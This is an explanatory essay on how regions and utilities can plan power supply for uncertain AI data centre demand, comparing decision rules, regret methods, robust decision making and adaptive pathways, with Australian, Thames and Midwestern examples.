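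In McDonald and Siegel's formula, the risk that an opportunity disappears has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the earlier example, a 10% chance each year of losing the opportunity raises ρ from 2% to 12% and β from 2 to 4. The region should then build once expected benefits reach 1.33 times the cost, or about $10.7 billion, instead of waiting for $16 billion.

Long construction times weaken the case for waiting even if the developer stays. A company that waits for high demand before ordering a plant will miss several years of high prices while it builds. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) shows that uncertainty discourages investment when construction is quick, but a moderate amount can encourage it when construction is slow enough. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that, with plausible figures, uncertainty can lead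 a company to build slightly earlier but on a smaller scale. For assets with five-year queues, this supports building a first stage early more than it supports a long wait.

Building a small first stage can also produce information. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone built, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". The region learns about AI capabilities in this way, but it can learn how much power this campus draws only by connecting part of it. Gathering that evidence takes time, because data centres fill up over several years.

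A sensible decision for one investor may harm everyone else. Crosier and colleagues argue that high electricity prices may fail to bring enough new supply in time when construction is slow, uncertain and irreversible. They cite a warning from Calvin Butler, head of the utility Exelon, that some regions could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027. An investor that delays building a power plant keeps the benefit of waiting, while households and businesses suffer much of the harm from a shortage. Similarly, a developer that reserves grid capacity in three regions gains flexibility cheaply, but it may keep other customers waiting in all three.

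The news also has to be reliable and arrive in time. Suppose the region spends $0.5 billion on preparation, but its information in 2029 is correct only 80% of the time. The value of the plan falls from $2.0 billion to $1.0 billion, because the region will sometimes build for a campus that stays half empty and sometimes refuse one that would have filled up. If the information is correct only 70% of the time, the plan is worth $0.5 billion, no better than building at once. News about AI could easily be this unreliable, given how far forecasters moved their dates within 2026.

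All these calculations also depend on the probability that the campus will fill up. This table shows the value of each plan, in billions of dollars, at different probabilities, using the original figures and assuming the news is reliable.

| Chance that the campus fills up | Build now | Wait without preparing | Prepare, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
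| 80% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Preparing is the best choice at any probability between 25% and 75%. A consultant who puts the probability at 80% would prefer to build at once, but by that estimate preparing first would be only $0.3 billion worse for the region. A consumer advocate who puts it at 30% would see building at once as $2.7 billion worse than preparing. The two could agree to prepare without agreeing on the probability, provided they accept the other figures. They may dispute those figures, because nobody knows what a full campus would be worth to the region or how much a late start would cost.

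## Choosing a plan when probabilities are disputed

The consultant and the consumer advocate could agree to prepare first because that plan did well enough under both of their probabilities. Sometimes no plan does, and the region then needs a way to choose without settling who is right about AI. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this, which are all easy to calculate but can lead to different choices.

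### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose the region can build all 2 GW of supply now, build it in stages, or wait and order only what the campus turns out to need. The table gives the total cost of each plan in billions of dollars. These invented figures include construction, the upkeep of idle equipment and the harm done by supplying power late. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for the future that occurs.

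| Plan | Surge | Delay | Shortfall | Average at equal odds | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all now | 8 (0) | 10 (2) | 9 (6) | 9.0 | 10 | 6 |
| Build in stages | 10 (2) | 8 (0) | 4 (1) | 7.3 | 10 | 2 |
| Wait | 14 (6) | 9 (1) | 3 (0) | 8.7 | 14 | 6 |

A plan's expected cost is the sum of its cost in each future multiplied by that future's probability. If the three futures are equally likely, staging has the lowest expected cost. If the surge has probability p and the other two futures share the rest equally, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 8p + 9.5(1 − p) for building everything now and 10p + 6(1 − p) for staging. Building now is cheaper on average only if p is above about 64%. At the consultant's 80%, building now saves an average of $0.9 billion compared with staging. At the advocate's 30%, staging saves an average of $1.85 billion compared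 with building now.

A region that does not trust any of these probabilities could use the minimax cost rule, which chooses the plan whose worst possible cost is lowest. Building now and staging tie at $10 billion, and waiting comes last. The rule makes sense for anyone who could be ruined by one very large bill. But as Zachary (2016) points out in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, one future that is expensive under every plan can decide the result, however unlikely it is. Suppose the region adds a future in which fuel prices soar, and building now costs $20 billion, staging $21 billion and waiting $22 billion. The rule would then favour building now over staging because of a $1 billion difference in that one future.

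The minimax regret rule avoids this problem by comparing regrets instead of costs. The statistician Leonard Savage described it in 1951, and grid planners call it least-worst regret. If c(x, s) is the cost of plan x in future s, the regret is

R(x, s) = c(x, s) − the lowest cost of any plan in s

and the rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Staging wins clearly, because it is never more than $2 billion worse than the best plan. The soaring fuel price makes no difference, since the regrets in that future are only 0, 1 and 2.

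Regret doesn't measure total cost, though. Building now and waiting have the same largest regret, $6 billion, but the region pays $9 billion in the first case and $14 billion in the second. If it cannot borrow more than $12 billion, the second case is a crisis because the region cannot cover the cost.

The fourth rule, satisficing, deals with limits of this kind. Herbert Simon, who coined the term in the 1950s, argued that people usually look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In planning, this means setting a standard and choosing a plan that meets it in as many futures as possible. If the region sets a cost limit of $10 billion, building now and staging both pass in all three futures. If the limit is $9 billion, every plan passes in two. If it is $8 billion, staging passes in two and each of the others passes in one. The rule needs no probabilities, but the result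 depends heavily on the limit, so the region should have a reason for it, such as the amount it can borrow.

Staging ranks first or ties for first under all four rules unless the surge is very likely. The region would therefore gain little from arguing about which rule is right.

### How a rejected plan can change the choice

The regret rule has a stranger weakness. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, which is to build 3 GW now and sell the extra power to other campuses. In the surge, profits from these sales reduce the plan's overall cost to $3 billion. The plan costs $16 billion in the delay and $14 billion in the shortfall, because even more equipment stands idle. The regrets are now as follows.

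| Plan | Surge | Delay | Shortfall | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all 2 GW now | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Build in stages | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Wait | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Build 3 GW now | 0 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

The region rejects the new plan, which ties for last. But it also switches from staging to building all 2 GW now, although neither of those plans has changed. Zachary calls it somewhat illogical that the choice between two plans should depend on a third.

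The new plan lowers the best possible cost in the surge from $8 billion to $3 billion, which adds $5 billion to every other plan's regret in that future. Ranking those plans by average regret would give the same order as before, because every average would rise by the same amount. Ranking them by largest regret can give a different order, because different plans have their largest regret in different futures. Building now still has its largest regret in the shortfall, even with the extra $5 billion in the surge, so its largest regret does not change. Staging has its largest regret in the surge, so its largest regret rises by the full $5 billion.

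One defence is that if the new plan really could supply the surge for $3 billion, staging would give up a bigger opportunity than anyone had realised. Officials also know that critics will later judge them against whatever they could have done. This explains why people feel regret in this way, and it may be a good reason for an official who wants to keep their job. It is a weaker reason for the region, whose bills for staging and for building now would be the same as before.

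The region could repair the rule by first excluding any plan that might cost more than it can afford. A $12 billion limit would exclude both the 3 GW plan and waiting. Staging would then win again, with a largest regret of $2 billion, compared with $5 billion for building now. The region could also repeat the calculation with each plan left out in turn. Decision makers should know before they vote whether removing a losing plan changes the winner.

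A third repair is to multiply each regret by the probability of its future. With the surge at 25%, the delay at 35% and the shortfall at 40%, the largest weighted regret is 1.75 for staging and 2.4 for building 2 GW now, so staging wins even with the fourth plan on the list. But this result depends on the disputed probabilities, and if the three futures were equally likely, building now would still win.

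### Why the most extreme futures matter most

Zachary proves that when planners are choosing an amount, such as how many gigawatts to buy, the regret rule's answer depends on only two scenarios. The proof assumes that the cost curves are convex, which roughly means that each step further from the best amount adds more cost than the last. The two scenarios are usually those with the highest and lowest demand, and adding any number of scenarios between them does not change the answer.

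In 2016, when Zachary was writing, Britain, for example, used least-worst regret to decide how much conventional generating capacity to secure several years ahead. Each additional gigawatt adds about the same amount to the cost of capacity, while the expected cost of shortages falls roughly exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional gigawatt halves the expected cost of shortages, and that the ideal purchase is 4 GW larger in the highest scenario than in the lowest. Planners using the rule would then buy 2.4 GW more than the lowest scenario's ideal. This is more than halfway to the highest scenario's ideal because the cost of buying too little rises faster than the cost of buying too much. If the highest scenario's ideal rose by another gigawatt, they would buy 3.2 GW more than the lowest scenario's ideal.

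This method is less exposed to the problem of rejected plans because planners choose from a continuous range of amounts. The best purchase for every scenario is already in that range, so nobody can add a better one. But the result still depends on which scenarios are included, which gives whoever writes the most extreme AI forecast a lot of influence over data centre plans. A scenario in which superhuman AI researchers need every available gigawatt could raise the amount a region builds even if nobody thinks it likely. Leaving it out because it sounds strange would affect the plan just as much, and the forecasts that sounded strange in 2025 have often been more accurate than the moderate ones.

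Zachary advises examining the extreme scenarios carefully and asking whether they are reasonable. This is sensible, but it reintroduces the judgement about likelihood that the method was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide that 3 GW is worth planning for and 30 GW is not.

### Weighted regret in Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which plans the main grid of eastern and south-eastern Australia, uses probabilities and regret together to choose between candidate plans. According to its *ISP Methodology* (2025), it must rank the plans by their average net benefit across several scenarios, weighted by probability. It may then rank them again by "least-worst weighted regret", which means multiplying a plan's regret in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and comparing the plans by their largest result.

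AEMO gives an invented example with seven plans and four scenarios, in which a different plan comes first in each of the two rankings. The table shows the benefits of those two plans in millions of Australian dollars.

| | Scenario A (40%) | Scenario B (25%) | Scenario C (25%) | Scenario D (10%) | Weighted average | Largest weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 4 | 136 | 368 | 131 | 193 | 198 | 9 |
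| Plan 7 | 126 | 351 | 141 | 194 | 193 | 7 |
| Best of all seven | 144 | 368 | 167 | 201 | | |

Plan 4's average benefit is about $5 million higher than Plan 7's. Its weak point is scenario C, where it falls 36 short of the best plan, and a quarter of 36 is 9. Plan 7 includes a smaller and cheaper project, which reduces the risk of overinvestment in scenario C. AEMO treats the $5 million difference as the price of that lower risk.

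Zachary's objection applies to this example too, and weighting the regrets does not resolve it. The best result in scenario C, 167, comes from plans 3 and 6, neither of which wins either ranking. Without them, the best result in that scenario would be 141, plan 4's largest weighted regret would fall to 3, and plan 4 would win both rankings.

AEMO's way of drawing up the list gives better protection. It first searches for the cheapest plan in each scenario, then builds the other candidates from those plans. Plan 3 is on the list because it is the cheapest for scenario C, so AEMO would not drop it. A late proposal can change the regrets only if it is cheaper in some scenario than the plan the search found. The region could do the same by searching for the best plan for each future before comparing any of them. That search would have found the 3 GW plan at the start or shown that the profits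 were unrealistic.

AEMO must also drop any plan without a positive net benefit in the most likely scenario, which is a form of satisficing. If it departs from the ranking by average benefit, it must explain why and show that the choice reflects how much risk consumers want to take. It consults a consumer panel about this.

### Data centres in the June 2026 plan

AEMO's *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026) applied the method to three scenarios. A panel of 25 experts judged 18 assumptions, such as demand and technology trends, and AEMO combined their answers into probabilities of 46% for Step Change, the central scenario, and 27% each for Slower Growth and Accelerated Transition. AEMO explored about 1,000 possible plans and shortlisted 34. It ranked these by weighted average benefit, then considered the regret from building for one scenario when another occurs.

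In Step Change, data centres use 34 TWh in 2050, almost 10% of electricity demand. Two 2 GW campuses running at full power all year would use about as much, so one more campus like the one in the running example would raise the forecast by half. AEMO acknowledges that the figures for the 2030s and 2040s are very uncertain. It deals with this partly through the differences between its three scenarios and partly through a separate test with higher demand from data centres and other industries.

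In that test, the chosen plan remained close to the cheapest, and the ranking of the candidates barely changed. More demand made the transmission lines more valuable but also required more generation and storage. These results are good evidence that the choice of lines is robust to higher demand, since lines between regions can serve many different customers. They don't show that anyone can decide now how many power plants to build for data centres, because that number changed with demand.

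The test also has no assigned probability, so it does not enter the weighted averages. AEMO used it to check whether a different plan would be safer, and found none. The test covers only demand that is higher than expected. AEMO leaves the risk that data centres use less to the Slower Growth scenario, in which the economy is weaker and some large industrial users close. That scenario does not represent an AI bust in an otherwise healthy economy, which would matter more to a region with a single very large customer.

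Planners revise their extreme scenarios. The 2024 plan's Green Energy Exports scenario assumed large exports of hydrogen and other green energy. AEMO replaced it with Accelerated Transition after those assumptions were judged too optimistic in consultation. Expectations for data centres have risen, and their growth has exceeded earlier plans' forecasts. The planning framework is also under review, with a deadline of July 2027. *Review of the integrated system plan framework* (2026), from AEMC, the commission that writes Australia's electricity rules, reports that stakeholders' submissions questioned the modelling and the transparency of its assumptions.

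### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Three scenarios and a handful of tests may still miss the combination of events that causes trouble. Robust Decision Making, a method that Lempert, Popper, Bankes and others developed at RAND, starts from a plan and searches for such combinations. It usually has five steps:

1. The parties agree on what they can control, what is uncertain, how to model the results, and what would count as failure.
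2. Analysts run a proposed plan through many futures, often thousands, without giving them probabilities.
3. They search the failures for a few conditions that most of them share.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again.
5. The parties compare what the revisions cost with what they prevent, and only then discuss how likely the dangerous conditions are.

As an invented example, suppose the region's staged plan supplies 0.5 GW from 2031, and the region orders turbines for the other 1.5 GW in 2029 if the campus needs them. The parties agree that the plan fails if the campus is at least 1 GW short for three years or more.

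As in the earlier example, the developer's customers need 1 GW in 2027, and the campus can use at most 2 GW. By 2031, customers may run 4, 8, 16 or 32 times as many tasks as in 2027. The electricity per task may halve every year, every two years or every four years. Turbines may take three, five or seven years to arrive. Combining these possibilities gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 futures.

The plan fails in 16 of the 36 futures. In all 16, growth in use is at least double the gain in efficiency, and turbines take five years or more. None of the other 20 futures meets both conditions. Real results are rarely this tidy, so analysts check how many of the failures a set of conditions covers and how many successes it wrongly includes.

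If the region reserves turbines in 2027 instead of ordering them in 2029, they arrive two years earlier and the number of failures falls to eight, all of which involve a seven-year wait. The region could add rented turbines to the plan, or ask the developer to accept less power for a few years, and then test the plan against the futures again.

Probabilities come in at the end, when the question is much narrower. Suppose the reservation costs $0.2 billion and a long shortage would cost the region $2 billion. Reserving is then worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a shortage, which it does when a surge in demand coincides with a five-year wait. Suppose also that everyone puts the chance of a five-year wait at 50%, whether or not demand surges. The consultant, who thinks a surge is 80% likely, then estimates a 40% chance that the reservation prevents a shortage. The advocate,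 who thinks a surge is 30% likely, estimates 15%. Both estimates are above 10%, so both people should support the reservation even though they still disagree about AI.

The method is attractive mainly because it replaces an argument about when transformative AI will arrive with a more manageable one about turbine queues and deposits. It also makes it harder for anyone to win the argument by choosing a convenient scenario, because the search covers all the combinations.

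But people still choose the ranges and the model. Adding more futures with rapid growth would raise the failure rate of 16 in 36, so that rate should not be read as a 44% probability of failure. More computing will not reveal a risk that the model leaves out, such as a government ban on large training runs or a developer moving elsewhere. The results also depend on how failure is defined. A consumer group might also count more than 1 GW standing idle for five years as a failure. The region would then have to check every revision against both kinds of failure, and there may be no plan that avoids both in every future.

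### A model of overbuilding in the Midwest

Many US utilities are planning new gas plants for data centres. In the plans that the clean-energy nonprofit RMI tracks, total gas capacity expected by 2035 rose from 275 GW to 350 GW between December 2022 and March 2026. RMI's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* models what could happen if some of the data centres do not come. Using public data on a mid-sized Midwestern utility, it compares two strategies. Under "gas-first", the utility builds enough combined-cycle gas plants to serve all the potential data centres. Under the "portfolio" strategy, the utility uses a computer model to find the cheapest mix of solar, storage, gas and flexible demand for the whole system.

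The table shows the five scenarios, in billions of dollars a year. The last column, calculated from the savings RMI reports, gives the extra cost over the cheapest plan modelled for the demand that arrives.

| Scenario | Strategy | Planned for | What arrives | Fixed costs | Fuel and other running costs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas-first | High demand | High demand | 3.0–3.2 | 1.6–1.8 | 0.3 |
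| 2 | Portfolio | High demand | High demand | 3.0–3.2 | 1.6–1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | Gas-first | High demand | Low demand | 3.0–3.2 | 0.9–1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | Portfolio | High demand | Low demand | 3.0–3.2 | 0.9–1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Portfolio | Low demand | Low demand | 2.2 | 0.9–1.2 | 0 |

Fixed costs depend mostly on the demand that the utility plans for, and running costs on the demand that arrives. If the utility builds for data centres that never come, it spends less on fuel but has to recover the same fixed costs from fewer sales. If those costs are spread across all customers, the generation part of electricity rates rises by 19% under the portfolio strategy, or $94 a year for an average household, and by 23% under gas-first, or $118 a year.

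These increases are relative to the same plan when all the demand arrives. A comparison with a correct forecast is closer to regret and gives a slightly higher figure. A household pays $101 a year more under the overbuilt portfolio than if the utility had planned for low demand from the start. Under gas-first it pays another $52. The figures leave out transmission and distribution, which usually make up an even larger share of the bill, so the whole bill would rise by a smaller percentage unless the utility had also overbuilt its lines.

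The portfolio is cheaper than gas-first whether or not the data centres come, so a utility that trusts the model can choose between the two plans without probabilities or a special decision rule. The result still depends on RMI's assumptions about fuel prices, solar costs and how much demand is flexible. RMI campaigns for a faster move to clean energy, so it would be useful to see whether a model built by a gas utility gave the same result.

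RMI also lists what the portfolio strategy builds by 2030 in every case: at least 696 MW of gas, 4,341 MW of solar, 327 MW of batteries, 250 MW of long-duration storage and 1,085 MW of flexible demand. It says these resources keep their value across a wide range of outcomes. That is a rather strong claim, because the strategy produces only two different sets of plants, one for high demand and one for low, and the list is what they have in common. But the list is a practical place to start, because the utility can order what appears in both plans while people argue about the rest, which for high demand includes several more gigawatts of gas.

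The table omits the case where the utility plans for low demand and high demand arrives. RMI did not price it because this kind of model poorly represents the resulting harms, which include late connections, lost revenue for the utility and slower local growth. RMI adds that overinvestment has historically been the more common mistake in US utility forecasts. That is a good reason to take overbuilding seriously, but underbuilding could still be more expensive when it does happen.

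Without this figure, the utility cannot use the model to choose between planning for high and low demand. Under the regret rule, planning for high demand with the portfolio is better only if underbuilding would cost more than $0.7 billion a year. Under the expected-cost rule, this threshold falls as the probability of high demand rises, from about $1.6 billion a year at 30% to about $0.18 billion at 80%.

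Whether underbuilding costs that much depends on whose losses count. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, so a developer left waiting with its chips already bought could easily lose more than $1.6 billion in a year. Households near the campus would lose little beyond some jobs and tax revenue. A regulator who counts the developer's losses will therefore tend to plan for high demand, and one who counts only existing customers' bills will tend to plan for low demand, even if they agree on every probability.

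## Plans that change when agreed signals appear

The utility in RMI's model has to bet on high or low demand because it decides everything at once. It could instead make only the decisions that cannot wait, and agree in advance what evidence would justify each later step. Water engineers developed the best-known method of this kind, because flood defences last as long as power lines and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

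### How adaptive pathways work

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out an eight-step planning method and tries it on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. Planners first define success, which for the lake meant no floods for 100 years, water shortages no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. They then look for futures in which present policy would miss these goals, and list actions that could help.

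In the fourth step, planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting the standard. Haasnoot and colleagues call this point an adaptation tipping point, and the date it arrives the action's "sell-by date". The date depends on the scenario, since a dyke becomes too low sooner if the sea rises faster. A rough range is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now. For the IJsselmeer, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that present policy would work for about 30 years and that improving the existing system would add about ten.

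The fifth step is to join the actions into something like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can change to another line. In the paper's example, the current policy fails after four years. Two of the replacements last the whole century, but another lasts only about five years, so planners who choose it must switch again. The map also helps planners spot lock-in. If the Dutch bought large pumps and kept the lake at its present level, they could no longer raise it to store more fresh water.

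People disagree about which route is best, so the sixth step is to pick a few that suit different views. In the seventh, planners choose signposts, which are the quantities they will monitor, and triggers, which are the values that set off a prepared action. The action may protect the plan, correct it or take advantage of good news. If the plan's basic assumptions have failed, planners start again. The last step is to write down what to do now, what to prepare so that later routes stay open, and what to monitor.

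Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the Dutch case heavily and present it as a first, tentative test. London has used a similar approach for longer.

### What the Thames plan changed

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that protects London from high tides and storm surges. In 2012 the British government approved Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the barrier and the walls around it. According to *Taking an adaptive approach*, by the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, the agency updates the plan every ten years. Every five years it checks indicators such as sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes.

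One signpost is how often the gates close. If they close too often, the Environment Agency cannot maintain them properly and they become less reliable. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* gives the recommended limit as 50 closures a year. Carbon Brief (2014) counted four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 between 2000 and early 2014. The winter of 2013–14 had 43 by mid-February, 38 of them because of river flooding. One wet winter can therefore bring the count close to the limit without any change in the sea, so planners need to know why the gates closed as well as how often.

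The first full update, in 2023, changed several dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Decide what will replace the present barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
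| Have the replacement working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected, which gave no reason to change the 2070 date. But the Thames Barrier was closing more often. Higher walls upstream let the barrier stay open for more high tides, so its gates can last longer.

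The other changes reflected revised planning more than changes in the river. The agency now allows 30 years instead of 20 between choosing a replacement and having it in use, and two to three times as long as before to plan the downstream walls. In 2012 it favoured two replacement options, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved much closer together, so it kept them all open.

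By August 2026, senior officials had told ministers that London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If a replacement takes 30 years, ministers must choose one by 2030 to have it in 2060, and should have chosen by 2020 to have it in 2050. IET, the engineering institution, reports a cost of at least £20 billion, more than the £16.2 billion the agency estimated for the entire plan from 2023 to 2100, including a new barrier. The reviews have worked well for detecting change and moving deadlines, but nobody yet knows whether a government will pay when a deadline moves a decade or two earlier.

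### A pathway map for the 2 GW campus

The region can draw a similar map. As before, its plan fails if the campus is at least 1 GW short of power for three years or more. Suppose the region also accepts the consumer group's condition that the plan fails if more than 1 GW stands idle for five years. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Action | Total supply | Time needed | Works until: surge | Works until: delay | Works until: shortfall |
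|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: full-size line and 0.5 GW of supply | 0.5 GW | 4 years, from 2027 | 2034 | 2039 | no limit |
| Bridge: 0.6 GW of rented turbines and batteries for four years | 1.1 GW | 2 years | 2038 | 2043 | not needed |
| Second stage: 1.5 GW of permanent plant | 2 GW | 5 years | no limit | no limit | five years after opening |

In the surge, the campus is 1.5 GW short from 2031, so the first stage alone fails in 2034. The region would have to order the second stage by 2029, two years before the campus opens. If the bridge is ready in 2031, the shortage stays below 1 GW until 2035 and the plan lasts until 2038, so the region can wait until 2033 to order. By then it will have two years of meter readings from the campus. If the wait for turbines grows to seven years, the order deadline moves to 2027 without the bridge and 2031 with it.

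Utilities already use several kinds of bridge. *Resource Adequacy with Large Loads* (2026), from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid specialists, describes programmes in which large customers use less electricity when supply is short, and arrangements in which they bring their own new generation. Some utilities temporarily stop connecting large customers.

A quick fix can also obstruct the long-term plan. If the region builds a small line through the only available corridor, it may have nowhere to put the 2 GW line later. ESIG (2026) recommends "speed-aware planning", which means checking that each quick fix is compatible with a long-term plan. In the shortfall scenario, the region never orders the second stage and looks for other customers for the spare capacity on its line.

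### Which signals deserve attention

A signpost is useful if it changes what people do. Suppose ordering the second stage makes sense only when the chance that the campus will fill up is above 60%. The consumer advocate puts it at 30%. By Bayes' rule, a signal would persuade the advocate only if it were at least 3.5 times as likely to appear before a campus that fills up as before one that does not:

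(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 3.5

Cheaper steps can be taken on weaker evidence. The $0.2 billion turbine reservation was worthwhile at both 30% and 80%, so the region can make it immediately and needs a trigger only for the expensive step. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Signpost | Earliness | Reliability for this campus | Ease of gaming | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability and research speed | high | low | moderate | more frequent reviews, studies, permits |
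| AI revenue and use of installed chips | medium | medium | moderate | keeping or selling reserved turbines, arranging a bridge |
| Signed power contracts with money at risk | low to medium | high | low, if the sum is large | ordering the second stage |

Advances in AI capability give the earliest warning, but they are only loosely related to electricity demand. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic led some forecasters to bring their dates forward, but a utility could not use it to determine whether a data centre campus would fill up. AI companies also control much of the evidence, and a developer can quote whichever benchmark makes demand look strongest. A region that uses this signal should choose its measures in advance and require at least two independent ones to agree before changing its plans.

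Revenue measures demand more directly, because customers have paid. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 would have been a good reason for a region to take the surge more seriously. But companies choose how they calculate run-rate revenue, and some of the money circulates between AI companies and their suppliers. A high share of chips in use may also reflect the owner's research rather than sales. The rental price of a chip-hour is a useful check because it should fall soon after a glut begins. These figures all cover the whole industry, so they cannot show which region a developer will choose.

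Requests for power are local and come early, but they are a poor signal because they cost so little to make. Large customers in Texas requested 232 GW to be supplied by 2030, but the state planned for only about 50 GW, according to ESIG's *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (2026). Contracts become informative when customers have something to lose. RMI reports that after AEP Ohio and Indiana Michigan Power introduced tariffs for large customers, AEP Ohio's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third and Indiana Michigan Power's fell by about half.

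The larger the deposit a developer puts at risk, the stronger the evidence its signature gives that it will need the power. Suppose a developer gains $3 billion from having power ready if it needs the campus, and forfeits its deposit if it doesn't need the campus. With a $1 billion deposit, the developer gains on average by signing whenever the chance of needing the campus is above 25%. The deposit would have to be $5 billion before a signature implied a chance above 62.5%, the region's own threshold for building everything at once. A smaller deposit may still be useful, but the region should combine it with other evidence, such as building work on the site, orders for transformers and the arrival of chips.

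Regulators may struggle to get this evidence. Eberle and Kadoch (2026) point out in *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* that non-disclosure agreements cover much of the data regulators need, and that regulators may need new laws to compel data centre companies to provide it. A region's power to demand disclosure is greatest before it signs any agreement.

### Is the warning long enough?

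A trigger works only if there is time left to act on it. The condition is

W ≥ L − P + D

where W is the warning the signal gives, L is the full lead time, P is the part of that time which early work has already removed, and D is the delay between the signal and the decision to act.

The region's map assumes a line that takes four years, but many take seven. If the region waits until construction of the campus begins, it may have only two years' warning, and a seven-year line will be five years late. The trigger works only if the region has already done at least five years of the work. If surveys, permits, land purchases and the wait for transformers take five years and construction takes two, the region has to finish everything except construction before the signal appears. If it also needs a one-year hearing before it can start building, it has to do six years of work early, including some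 of the construction.

Early work can expire because permits lapse, landowners want to be paid again, and a manufacturer will not hold a place in the queue forever. The region therefore has to keep paying to preserve its shorter lead time. At some point it may be simpler to build the line, which is one reason the full-size line is in the first stage of the map.

*From Resilient and Ready to Used and Useful* (Burg, Westfallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chicago utility ComEd sets triggers in a similar way. ComEd compares how long each remedy takes with how fast local needs are growing, and can start work when, for example, electric cars reach a certain share in an area. If demand rises steadily, the trigger should be the limit minus the growth expected during the remaining lead time. Suppose the region's first stage is full at 0.5 GW, and a turbine reservation has cut the wait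 for the second stage to three years. If the campus adds 0.1 GW a year, the region should order when the campus draws 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2 GW. If it adds 0.25 GW a year, the trigger is −0.25 GW, so the region should have ordered a year before the campus opened. Meter readings are a good trigger for growth spread across thousands of car owners but may come too late for a single very large customer.

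The interval between reviews also matters. If reviews happen every five years, the average delay between evidence appearing at a random moment and the next review is 2.5 years, which is longer than the two-year warning. Annual reviews cut the average delay to six months.

### Can any grid plan keep up with AI?

AI capabilities and a single customer's power demand can now both change faster than anyone can build a power line. If a customer's demand doubled every ten months, as demand at the largest AI site has in Epoch AI's data, and reached 2 GW, it would have been 380 MW two years earlier and only 6 MW seven years earlier, too little for any planner to recognise a future 2 GW customer.

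Even if AI improves overnight, its power demand can rise only as fast as chips are installed in buildings with grid connections. A campus needs one or two years, while new generation and lines typically take three to seven, so a grid plan has to cover the gap. Early work and temporary power, such as rented turbines, can cover much of it for one campus. They may fail if every region rents turbines in the same year, because there will not be enough.

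Demand can fall faster than it rises. A developer can cancel its next order of chips in a week, but a region cannot recover the money it spent on a finished power line. After construction, a signal of falling demand can only help the region find another use for what it has built. This is a stronger reason to keep first stages small than to improve monitoring.

Forecasts will not remove the problem either. ESIG shows a dozen published forecasts of large-load demand that differ almost fourfold by 2030, only four years away. It recommends planning for several outcomes even in the near term, which is sensible because planners may get only two years of warning.

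### Do adaptive plans cost less?

EPRI, a research institute that works mainly for electric utilities, tests the idea in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Load Uncertainty*, using a model of long-term power system investment. The scenarios vary the size, timing, location and flexibility of new demand. Deterministic planning finds the cheapest plan for one future at a time, while adaptive planning looks for near-term actions and later adjustments that suit many futures. EPRI found that adaptive planning reduced expected costs, improved reliability and handled risk better.

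A saving is not surprising, because a plan that minimises expected cost over a set of scenarios should cost no more, on average over those scenarios, than a plan made for one of them. The size of the saving matters more, as does how well the plan copes with futures the modellers left out. A second EPRI paper, *Navigating Large and Uncertain Loads in Long-Term Planning*, describes the reliability of adaptive plans as comparable rather than better, so the lower cost is the more secure finding.

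According to EPRI's *Long-Term Electric System Planning Under Load Uncertainty*, adaptive plans tend to include a wider mix of resources, build solar power and short-duration storage earlier, and close existing dependable plants more slowly. Keeping an old plant open for a few years is a fairly cheap way to prepare for a surge in demand because there is no wait for construction, though it may mean more pollution.

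Other studies give figures for slightly different questions. *Stochastic Capacity Expansion Model Accounting for Uncertainties in Fuel Prices, Renewable Generation* (2025), which has an EPRI co-author, models the Midwestern grid with uncertain demand, gas prices and wind. Planning for the whole range reduced average costs by 4.5% compared with planning for a single set of assumptions. A more cautious version, which minimised costs in the costliest 5% of outcomes, saved 4.3% and added six more gigawatts of solar power. The model's construction schedule is fixed from 2020 to 2050, so the 4.5% saving includes the value of hedging at the start but not the extra value of changing course later. In an earlier EPRI study, plans of this type usually cost more to build but less on average once fuel prices varied.

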